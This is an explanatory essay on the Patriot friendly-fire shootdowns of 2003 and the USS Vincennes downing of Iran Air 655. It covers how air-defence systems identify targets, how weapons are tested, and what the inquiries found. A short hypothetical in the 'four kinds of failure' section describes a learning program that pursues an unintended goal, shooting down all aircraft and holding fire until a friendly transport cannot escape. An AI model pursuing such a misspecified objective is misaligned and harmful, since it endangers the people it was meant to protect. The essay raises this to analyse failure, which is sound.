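# The Patriot fratricides of 2003, the Vincennes and what weapons testing failed to catch

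## The weapons, their tests and four kinds of failure

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three airmen aboard. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on it. Armed forces call it fratricide when they mistakenly kill or shoot down their own or allied forces. The term doesn't cover a foreign airliner, but in all three shootdowns the crews misidentified what they were firing at.

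Patriot and Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, had both gone through military testing and entered service before these accidents. The official record makes it hard to determine why the tests did not prevent the accidents, because the inquiries disagree on how far the machines were at fault and their public versions contain little about testing.

### The engagement chain

An air-defence system works in a series of steps, each of which uses the result of the one before without checking it. The first is detection, in which a radar sends out pulses and picks up signals from aircraft, but also from hills, rain, birds and other people's transmitters. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, its record of a single presumed object. If it joins interference or stray echoes, it creates a false track, which records an object that doesn't exist but can look like any other track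 on a screen.

The next steps are classification and identification. Classification determines what kind of object the track is: an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Identification determines whose it is. A mistake in classification carries over into identification. Missiles have no transponders, so once a friendly jet is labelled a missile, the lack of a transponder reply seems normal.

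A person or the system then decides whether to fire. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes the whole cycle in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as observe, orient, decide and act. In his scheme, the radar detects and classifies, while people add outside information and apply their orders. An operator can still abort the missile after launch.

### Patriot

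Patriot is a truck-borne system that the US Army designed against aircraft and later adapted to ballistic missiles. Its basic fighting unit is the battery. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual older than the version of Patriot that fought in 2003, describes a battery with one radar that searches for, tracks and identifies targets and guides the missiles. The radar watches a sector of sky, steering its beam electronically rather than rotating its antenna. The crew works in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck that controls up to eight launchers by data link. It is the only manned part of the battery during an air battle.

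The station has two consoles and a communications post inside. The manual divides the work between the consoles. One operator starts and monitors engagements, while the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. So the Army had built in a check against fratricide by 1987, but both operators look at tracks from the same computer.

The battalion headquarters controls up to six batteries from a command post, which the Army calls the information and coordination central. The post has consoles similar to the batteries' but no radar of its own. When a battery has a stable track, it reports the track to the battalion, whose computer tries to match it with what other units detect. Matching is difficult because two radars can place the same aircraft in slightly different positions, either through measurement errors or because a crew set one of them up a little off its true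 bearing. It also requires working data links, and the manual has procedures for batteries that lose contact with the battalion.

Early Patriot missiles relied on the radar for guidance and exploded near the target. The PAC-3 missile, which first saw combat in 2003, carries its own radar seeker and destroys a target by hitting it. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later handbook chapter, lists a launcher's capacity as sixteen PAC-3 missiles or four of the older type.

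### Aegis

Aegis is the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, built to defend a group of ships against aircraft and missiles that arrive from several directions at once. Its radar, the AN/SPY-1, has four flat faces fixed to the ship's superstructure, which together cover 360 degrees. Computers turn the echoes into tracks and pass them to the combat information centre, a darkened room where the captain and a team of officers and operators direct the fighting.

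Large screens in that room show the surrounding aircraft and ships as symbols on a map. Smaller read-outs at the consoles give figures such as altitude and speed for the track an operator has selected. The ship's main anti-aircraft weapon is the Standard missile. The ship steers it towards the target, and a separate radar lights up the target for the last stretch so that the missile can home in on the reflection. A cruiser's team is much larger than the crew of a Patriot shelter, and its members learn much of what they know about a track by voice, over headsets, rather than from a screen.

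### Friend or foe, and who may fire

Both systems rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a coded radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder to reply. IFF has several modes. Airliners reply in a civil mode with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control. Mode 4, the encrypted military mode in use in 2003, is much harder to fake. Under the 1987 U.S. Army manual, only a target that gives a valid Mode 4 reply is labeled a "true friend," and operators can revoke that label but cannot assign it manually.

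A valid Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little. An enemy aircraft would not reply, but neither would any airliner, or an allied aircraft with a broken transponder, the wrong day's code or a switch in the wrong position.

In automatic identification mode, Patriot's software uses a score to assign every classification except true friend. A track with enough positive points becomes an assumed friend or a friend, one with enough negative points becomes hostile, and anything in between stays unknown. According to the manual, automatic identification is the preferred method because the computer is faster and more consistent than a person when a unit uses the criteria properly. The battalion enters those criteria, along with its defended sites and weapons control areas, before the battle, so it makes part of the judgement about who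 is an enemy hours or days before anyone sees a target.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a crew may fire. They commonly reserve most decisions for a higher headquarters and leave the crew a right of self-defence. Hawley explains that Patriot units operate under the control of a higher authority in another service, the Air Force.

The crew's role then depends on the engagement mode. In both modes the computer ranks eligible targets in a queue, most threatening first. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system works through the queue and fires unless a person stops it. The crew can then only veto launches, and how useful that veto is depends on how much time and information they have. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes engagements as nearly autonomous, with human interaction required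 only for the final launch decision. That description is wrong for automatic mode, where no launch waits for a human decision, though it is accurate for semi-automatic mode.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic. Patriot works lower down, where there is plenty. Hawley's main complaint is that its automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over. When Patriot first entered service, the guidance to units was not to use the mode at all. That changed because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step. The Safeguard story is one insider's recollection of a conversation, but his description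 of the two modes matches the Army's manual.

Aegis also offers settings that range from manual firing to automatic engagement.

### What testing covers and what acceptance means

American weapons go through two broad kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification. The PAC-3 missile's flight record, as listed by CSIS, is a fair example. The first flight, in September 1997, had neither a seeker nor a target. The missile hit a ballistic missile in March 1999 and cruise missiles in July 2000. In October 2001 it destroyed a cruise missile while an older Patriot missile brought down a target aircraft.

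An operational test puts the weapon in the hands of its users. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users in combat. Developmental and operational tests overlap in practice. CSIS lists the October 2001 shot among developmental tests but also describes it as the last of the initial operational tests. PAC-3 had a separate trial with Army users from March to June 2000.

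Congress and the Pentagon deliberately separated these testers from the developers. According to the National Academies, test agencies had often answered to the organisations developing the weapons, until reforms in 1971 gave the work to independent field commands and required reports to Congress. U.S. law now provides for a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who may only advise on developmental testing. It also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct a major programme's operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

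Before a major weapon goes into full production, the Director must report on it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a handbook from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, says the report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable in combat. In fiscal year 2004, DOT&E oversaw tests of about 200 systems and delivered such reports on 14.

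That is a real hurdle, but a favourable report covers only how a system performed under the conditions of the trials. Test coverage, the share of the conditions a system will meet in use that its tests have included, is never complete. Friendly traffic is an obvious thing to leave out, since a missile can look very effective on a range where everything in the air is a target. After Patriot's trials of 2004 and 2005, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a whole battalion requires simulators that load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

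Passing an acceptance test also does not guarantee that a weapon will perform well after later changes. Units enter new identification criteria, programmers issue new software, commanders rewrite the rules of engagement, and crews arrive with more or less training than the ones who took the test. Hawley describes another weakness, an "irreversible waterfall" in which most serious evaluation comes just before an official milestone, when the design is nearly finished and there is rarely money or time to go back and fix any problems found.

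### Four kinds of failure

"The system failed" can mean at least four different things. An invented battery that guards an airfield will do for all of them.

A malfunction, the familiar kind of failure, occurs when a part or program does not do what its specification says. For example, a corroded connector in the battery's IFF antenna loses half the replies it should receive, so a returning tanker aircraft appears on the screen as unknown.

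In a specification failure, the system does what it was specified to do, but the specification is wrong for the situation. Suppose the designers wrote a rule that any aircraft outside the published flight corridors counts as hostile. If a thunderstorm pushes a relief flight off its corridor, the software will classify it as hostile.

In a supervision failure, the people overseeing the system misread it or fail to correct it in time. For example, the software correctly changes a track's label from hostile to unknown, but the operator is on the radio to headquarters, misses the change and approves the shot based on the old label.

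In a goal failure, the system competently pursues an objective its makers did not intend. Suppose engineers train a learning program to protect an airfield, using simulated raids in which everything that flies near the field is an enemy. The program might instead learn to shoot down everything that flies near the field. In service it would track targets accurately and waste no missiles, but it would also shoot down a departing friendly transport, holding its fire until the transport was too close to escape.

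A specification failure and a goal failure can look the same, since in both the equipment works but shoots down the wrong aircraft. The difference shows when circumstances change. The corridor rule fails only when an aircraft leaves a corridor, and better corridors would fix it. With better corridors, a program that had learned to shoot down every aircraft would still do so some other way. If engineers reward a program for every aircraft it destroys, however, they have specified the wrong objective themselves, and the resulting failure could be classed as either kind.

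An accident can involve more than one kind of failure. The system labels the tanker unknown because of the corroded connector, then hostile because of the corridor rule, and the distracted operator doesn't stop the shot. Correcting any one of the three might have saved the aircraft, so people can argue for years over whether the machine or the crew was to blame without either side being wrong. Outsiders also need the specification to tell a malfunction from a specification failure, and the Army's public manual leaves out the weights in Patriot's engagement logic because they are classified.

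### The cases

The main official source on the 2003 incidents is the report of a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* summarises the findings and gives the death toll as three. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, date the loss of the Tornado to 24 March, while most accounts put it on the night of 22–23 March. They also say an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery on 25 March, while Fox News says the fighter bombed a radar. The 1991 death toll comes from a congressional watchdog's report that The Register (2004) reprints in part.

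| Date | System | What was hit | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Aegis (USS Vincennes) | Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner | 290 |
| 25 February 1991 | Patriot (Dhahran, Saudi Arabia) | US Army barracks, by an Iraqi Scud missile that Patriot did not intercept | 28 |
| 22–23 March 2003 | Patriot | British Tornado | 2 |
| 25 March 2003 | Patriot | A Patriot radar, by a US Air Force F-16 | 0 |
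| 2 April 2003 | Patriot | US Navy F/A-18 | 1 |
| 8 January 2020 | Tor-M1 (Iran) | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, an airliner | 176 |
| 22 December 2024 | Aegis (USS Gettysburg) | US Navy F/A-18 | 0 |

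## What the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns found

The Royal Air Force, the US Army and US Central Command (the headquarters that ran the war) investigated the 2003 Patriot accidents. The Defense Science Board wrote its own review after hearing from Army and Air Force investigators. Very little of this work is public. The British released six pages on the Tornado, Central Command issued short statements on the two shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board published a summary with three pages of text and kept the full report classified.

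Patriot had a narrower job in Iraq than it was designed for. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units had no air-defence role. They were there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range rockets that Iraq was firing at Kuwait, and they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A few weeks after the accidents, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, wondered why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when practically everything flying over Iraq was American or British. The answer is that the crews in both shootdowns believed they were firing at a missile.

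### Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, gives the fullest account of what happened on the ground. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF challenge brought no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They fired a PAC-2, the older of the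 two missile types in use, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The RAF board named eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot, beginning with its classification criteria. Patriot identifies a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its own airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft once the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

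A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right moments, but the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF challenge during the flight. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some faults of this kind produce no warning in the cockpit. Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, recalled in *Blue On Blue* that early news stories had blamed the dead crew for failing to turn the IFF on. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, deliberately or by accident.

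Mode 1, an older unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq also used, might have given the battery a second way to identify the Tornado as friendly, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. It is hard to tell how much more likely, because if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it would presumably not have replied in Mode 1 either. The published summary doesn't address this.

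The codes may have been missing because the battery was nearly cut off. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting without people. The RAF board thought the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had seen a wider picture of the airspace.

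The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had drilled them on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The remaining factors concerned the aircraft and its procedures. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' locations and range. A separate procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who didn't know that theirs had. The board also considered the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

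The RAF board made 12 recommendations, and the summary lists five, including more research on how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure. None of the published recommendations would change Patriot's classification criteria, even though the board put these first among its factors. The US controlled those criteria, so the British could only send the full report and ask liaison officers to follow up on what the US did.

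Central Command's version, released the same month, was much simpler. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its conclusion that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had caused the misidentification. The crew had followed procedure, the investigators found no negligence, and no one faced charges or discipline. The British and American investigators had shared their evidence, so they differed only in what they chose to call a cause. The transponder failure is a necessary part of the explanation, but the British summary is the better guide because it also tries to explain why Patriot mistook an aircraft with no transponder signal for a missile.

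#### Who fired

The sources conflict on whether the crew launched the missile or the system launched it automatically. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched it, and Central Command also wrote of the crew firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the soldiers as acting on the computer's recommendation, which is roughly how semi-automatic mode works. The Defense Science Board, however, called Patriot's operating protocol during the war "largely automatic". Hawley, who led the Army's human-factors study of the accidents, blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. He reports that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders looked for a way to keep batteries in that mode without letting them fire. This suggests that batteries had been in automatic mode before, though he never states outright that the battery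 that shot down the Tornado was.

Both versions could be partly right. Hawley writes that on the night of the second shootdown the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", so crews may have been able to choose automatic engagement for some kinds of target and not others. If so, the battery would have fired automatically at a ballistic missile but needed a person's consent to fire at an anti-radiation missile, though this is a guess. The evidence for a crew decision is stronger, because the RAF board had witness statements from both countries' personnel and described one. Whether the crew or the system made the decision probably mattered less than it seems, because a crew who had learned to trust the label, had no other source of information and had a minute to act would have been unlikely to stop an automatic launch.

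#### What kind of failure it was

The Tornado's IFF fault was a malfunction, and the broad missile criteria were a specification failure. There was also a supervision failure, but it is hard to blame on two or three soldiers who followed their rules and training. The people who put the battery into action without its communications equipment, its Mode 1 codes or any practice with false alarms were at least as responsible. The routing of the Tornado was a mistake in planning the airspace around the weapon, so it fits none of the four kinds well.

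*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, applies a method that McCarthy's supervisor, Nancy Leveson, developed for cases like this. Leveson argues that a complex system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable, because accidents also arise from how parts interact, and that an investigation will miss this if it stops at the first broken part or the last person to act. ZG710's transponder probably did fail, but transponders fail fairly often, and this fault was deadly only because the criteria, the training and the missing radio link left the crew with nothing else to go on.

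### The F-16 south of Najaf

On Monday 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press. (Watts and Bode's catalogue gives the date as 25 March, a day late.)

The reports differ on what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on to the F-16 in preparation for firing and that the pilot averted disaster by shooting first. The Associated Press, citing Central Command, mentioned only the lock. The Defense Science Board gives the incident one sentence, which states that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. If the battery was about to fire, Patriot had misidentified another friendly jet, but if its radar was only tracking the F-16, as it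 tracks other aircraft in its sector, the battery had done nothing wrong.

The pilot's mistake is the only one that everyone agrees on. Coyle supposed that the pilot knew a ground radar was tracking him but not whose it was, and thought he had done the right thing. If so, the closest label is a supervision failure, in which the pilot received an accurate warning but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The evidence is too thin to classify Patriot's part in the incident.

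### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that a battery could then stay in automatic mode but would not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before each shot. But returning a launcher to ready could now fire a missile, because the computer would engage any target it already had waiting.

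Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another pilot were flying two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings, which took more than 20 months to be published. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and decided that it and the troops it was defending were the target. As the reports came in, the operators at all three places grew more confident that they were detecting the same missile.

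Riggs had left Echo, the battery nearest the front, before that night, but Army sources told him what its crew saw. The system displayed the symbol for a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and it didn't look like any of the false tracks the soldiers had seen before. With seconds left, an officer at the command post told Echo to bring its launchers up.

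According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer running the battle at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In his account, the director only wanted to be prepared, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readying a launcher would do. Two PAC-3 missiles launched. White radioed that he had seen them launch and tried to evade them, but they hit him in less than ten seconds, according to what the Navy told his father.

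The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, but Central Command's wording seems to have been different. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of a December 2004 news report, quotes Central Command's summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". It adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, without saying how. A copied report is a weak source for the exact words of an official document, but the quotation agrees with Hawley and Riggs, whose sources also described an automated launch. The most likely reading is that nobody gave a separate order to fire.

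It is less clear what the radars had picked up. Central Command described a real aircraft that the operators mistook for a missile. Hawley describes a false track, which investigators later put down to electromagnetic interference with the radar. When the PAC-3s neared the supposed missile's position, they turned on their own radar seekers and found the F/A-18. In this account, no one had labelled White's jet a missile, but it was flying near the false track. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that Echo's radar clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region, and that the command post's screens showed the missile track and a second, unidentified target. That fits Hawley's account better, though Riggs also reported that friendly jets sometimes appeared as missiles.

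A quick check might have exposed the error either way. An operator could press a tab on the console to call up a track's flight data and see whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Echo's missiles launched before anyone could do this. About 100 miles to the south, another battery, Alpha, faced the same problem minutes or seconds later, when the other F/A-18 changed on its screen from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed danger and had more time, so they checked the flight data first and did not fire.

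### Ghost targets

Before the invasion, Riggs had watched false missile tracks appear on the screens of the battalion he was with. He once saw a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. Officers sent daily reports up the chain of command. An internal Army document, which John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org found on an Army website, recorded that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, and that no one had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. The company's on-site trainer could not make the system reproduce the tracks for practice.

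In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a critic of Patriot since the Gulf War of 1991, proposed an explanation based on how a radar measures distance. A radar times how long its pulse takes to reach an object and return, multiplies by the speed of light and halves the result. If two Patriot radars of the same type, in the same operating mode, are tracking one aircraft, some of the first radar's pulses will bounce off the aircraft and reach the second, which can mistake them for echoes of its own. If it does, it will calculate the wrong distance and place a ghost target in an empty part of the sky.

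Postol writes the error in the path length as dL = c dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is the difference between the times the two radars sent their pulses, and dR is the difference between their distances to the aircraft. Because a radar halves the path length to get the range, the ghost appears dL/2 away from the real aircraft.

This could also explain why a ghost looks fast. In an invented example, the timing of the two radars slips by seven microseconds every second. Light covers about 2.1 kilometres in seven microseconds, and radar halves the signal's round trip to get range, so the ghost's range changes by about one kilometre per second, or three times the speed of sound. That is about as fast as Riggs says the Iraqi missiles could fly, though the only real object is a much slower jet.

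If Postol is right, the agreement between the batteries on 2 April was much weaker evidence than the operators thought. A second report is good evidence only if it could have been wrong independently of the first, and several Patriot radars interfering with one another might all have reported missiles for the same reason. Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to have so many batteries working so close together. Interference between radars might also be why the trainer couldn't reproduce the tracks, if he was working with a single battery's equipment.

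Postol also thought that something was wrong with the missiles. He said they should have searched only a limited area after launch, but two of them made large course corrections to reach aircraft flying far from the paths of their intended targets. Hawley describes the same behaviour in the F/A-18's case but treats it as bad luck. On his account, the error was in the track, and the PAC-3 worked as designed when it searched for a target and found the F/A-18. Postol's view implies that a properly built missile would have missed the aircraft.

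Postol called his theory a guess in its title, and he worked without the classified data. In April 2003 he had suggested to the Los Angeles Times that the fault might lie in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals. His theory matches Hawley's remark about electromagnetic interference on the night of the second shootdown, but it fits the Tornado shootdown poorly. The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and found that its real flight profile met the missile criteria, so that shootdown can be explained without a ghost.

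The evidence needed to establish what caused the shootdowns may not exist. The Defense Science Board warned that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in the incidents. The board didn't explain why the data was lacking, but Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White were working, and that soldiers had long complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares.

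This uncertainty makes the F/A-18 harder to classify than the Tornado. The false track was a malfunction if Patriot's specification required it to reject signals from other Patriots, but a specification failure if nobody had thought of the problem, as Pike's remark suggests. The automatic launch was both a specification failure and a supervision failure, because the system did what it was designed to do when the launchers became operational, and the officer in charge didn't expect it. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, then head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told senators a week after White's death that the cause of such incidents might be both human and mechanical, and later publications have added little to that explanation.

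### The reprimand and the restrictions

Dennis White, the pilot's father and a former Air Force pilot, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want them punished. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley, however, reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand from a general officer for the tactical director.

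The two accounts are compatible if someone higher up rejected the recommendation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know the outcome. The accounts also disagree about what the soldiers did wrong. Central Command referred to a breach of procedure before the launch, while the Army board, according to Hawley, faulted the director for not aborting the missiles afterward, because it believed there was enough evidence by then to see the mistake.

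Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. The timing supports him. White's father said that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them, and the director would have had about that long to notice the contrary evidence, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and act. The earlier order to ready the launchers is easier to criticise, but the director was using a safeguard that commanders had improvised in the ten days since the Tornado was shot down, and it depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" rather than critical thinking, so it is odd to single out one officer for failing to think critically.

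Three days after White's death, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, said that every measure had been taken to avoid such incidents but that battlefield conditions made it impossible to rule them out. Burnham reported his remarks for the Air Force in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*. Hawley writes that the Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force controller. The exact date is uncertain, but Riggs's sources said that Echo still had authority to fire on the day after the shootdown, when its screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while it was out of contact with the command post. Its officers held their fire because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

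The new rule protected pilots but could have endangered troops on the ground. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the rule was never really tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

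### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. The same equipment and much the same habits also produced the shootdowns, which is why the board's criticisms are mostly about how well Patriot suited the war it was used in.

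The first shortfall the Defense Science Board listed was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". The Board was puzzled that the services had never fixed a weakness already familiar from training exercises. It called for a repair and for extra protection such as safe return corridors, routes along which friendly aircraft could fly home without depending on their transponders. The Tornado's crew thought their IFF was working, but a corridor that the batteries knew about would have protected them even without it.

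The second was poor situational awareness, meaning that units lacked a shared, current picture of what was in the air. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft all tracked targets over Iraq, and people tended to assume that these systems exchanged and matched their data. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors did not exist, and that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". A shared picture would probably have helped the Tornado, because the battery lacked even a normal link to its own headquarters. The case for this recommendation is weaker for the F/A-18, because those batteries were in touch with their command post, and exchanging reports made everyone more confident of something false. They needed information from a different kind of sensor, such as an AWACS, more than further reports from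 other Patriots.

The third shortfall was in Patriot itself. The Defense Science Board thought its operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. A largely automatic protocol, with operators who trust the software, makes sense against a mass missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The board proposed giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

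More human control alone would not necessarily have saved either aircraft. If the British account is right, the crew itself decided, wrongly, to fire at the Tornado. The standby order that followed was meant to give people more control, and it failed within two weeks. Both crews would have benefited from a reason to doubt the label and enough time to act on it, as Alpha Battery had. The Defense Science Board's reference to displays and training suggests a similar conclusion, but its public summary doesn't specify what the new displays should show or how crews should learn when not to believe them. Hawley, more specifically, wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know from experience when they can trust the system, and he considers the Army's changes since 2003 incomplete.

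The Defense Science Board also considered Patriot's future, because the Pentagon planned to merge it by about 2015 into MEADS, a new system the United States was developing with European firms. Each MEADS battery would have three radars covering 360 degrees and much better links to other units. The panel thought the MEADS design could incorporate the lessons of Iraq but expected a difficult transition, and it advised the Army to keep Patriot in good order in the meantime.

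The Army told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that it was already changing hardware, software and tactics, but gave no details. Raytheon declined an interview. In an email, its spokesman quoted the Defense Science Board as saying that two of the main shortfalls, combat identification and situational awareness, went beyond Patriot, but he did not mention the third.

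## What the inquiry into the Vincennes found

The inquiry into the Vincennes had much better evidence than the Patriot inquiries, and more of it is public. The ship's computers recorded the radar tracks, the transponder replies and most of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a staff officer at US Central Command, led the investigation and reported on 28 July 1988, less than four weeks after the accident. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' endorsements.

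The recordings do not show what the captain and his main advisers did at their own consoles, or include the internal voice circuit on which the crew reported to the captain. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, learned from the captain, Will Rogers, that the circuit was not recorded. The evidence of what Aegis measured is therefore good, but most of the evidence of what the crew said to one another comes from accounts they gave from memory after learning that they had shot down an airliner.

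### From take-off to launch

Fogarty's timeline uses Greenwich time, but the times given here are Iranian, which is three and a half hours ahead. At 09:45 on 3 July, the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at them. The Vincennes and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13. They were still fighting when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, which was 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the Bandar Abbas airfield with the Iranian military.

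The Vincennes's radar picked up the Airbus almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. Standing orders required ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator labelled the Airbus that way. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported that it was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had bought from the United States before its revolution. In the same minute a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

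At 10:21 the Vincennes told the regional commander that it would fire on an incoming F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander, who had no usable data link to check the report, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. When the airliner reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar emissions expected from a fighter. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner after another 21 seconds, eight miles from the ship and 13,500 feet up. All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds.

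The table compares the recordings with what the crew reported. The right-hand column combines what Rogers remembered hearing with the figures in a message the ship sent that evening.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout: 7,000 feet at 29 miles, 11,230 at 16 miles, 12,950 at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet |
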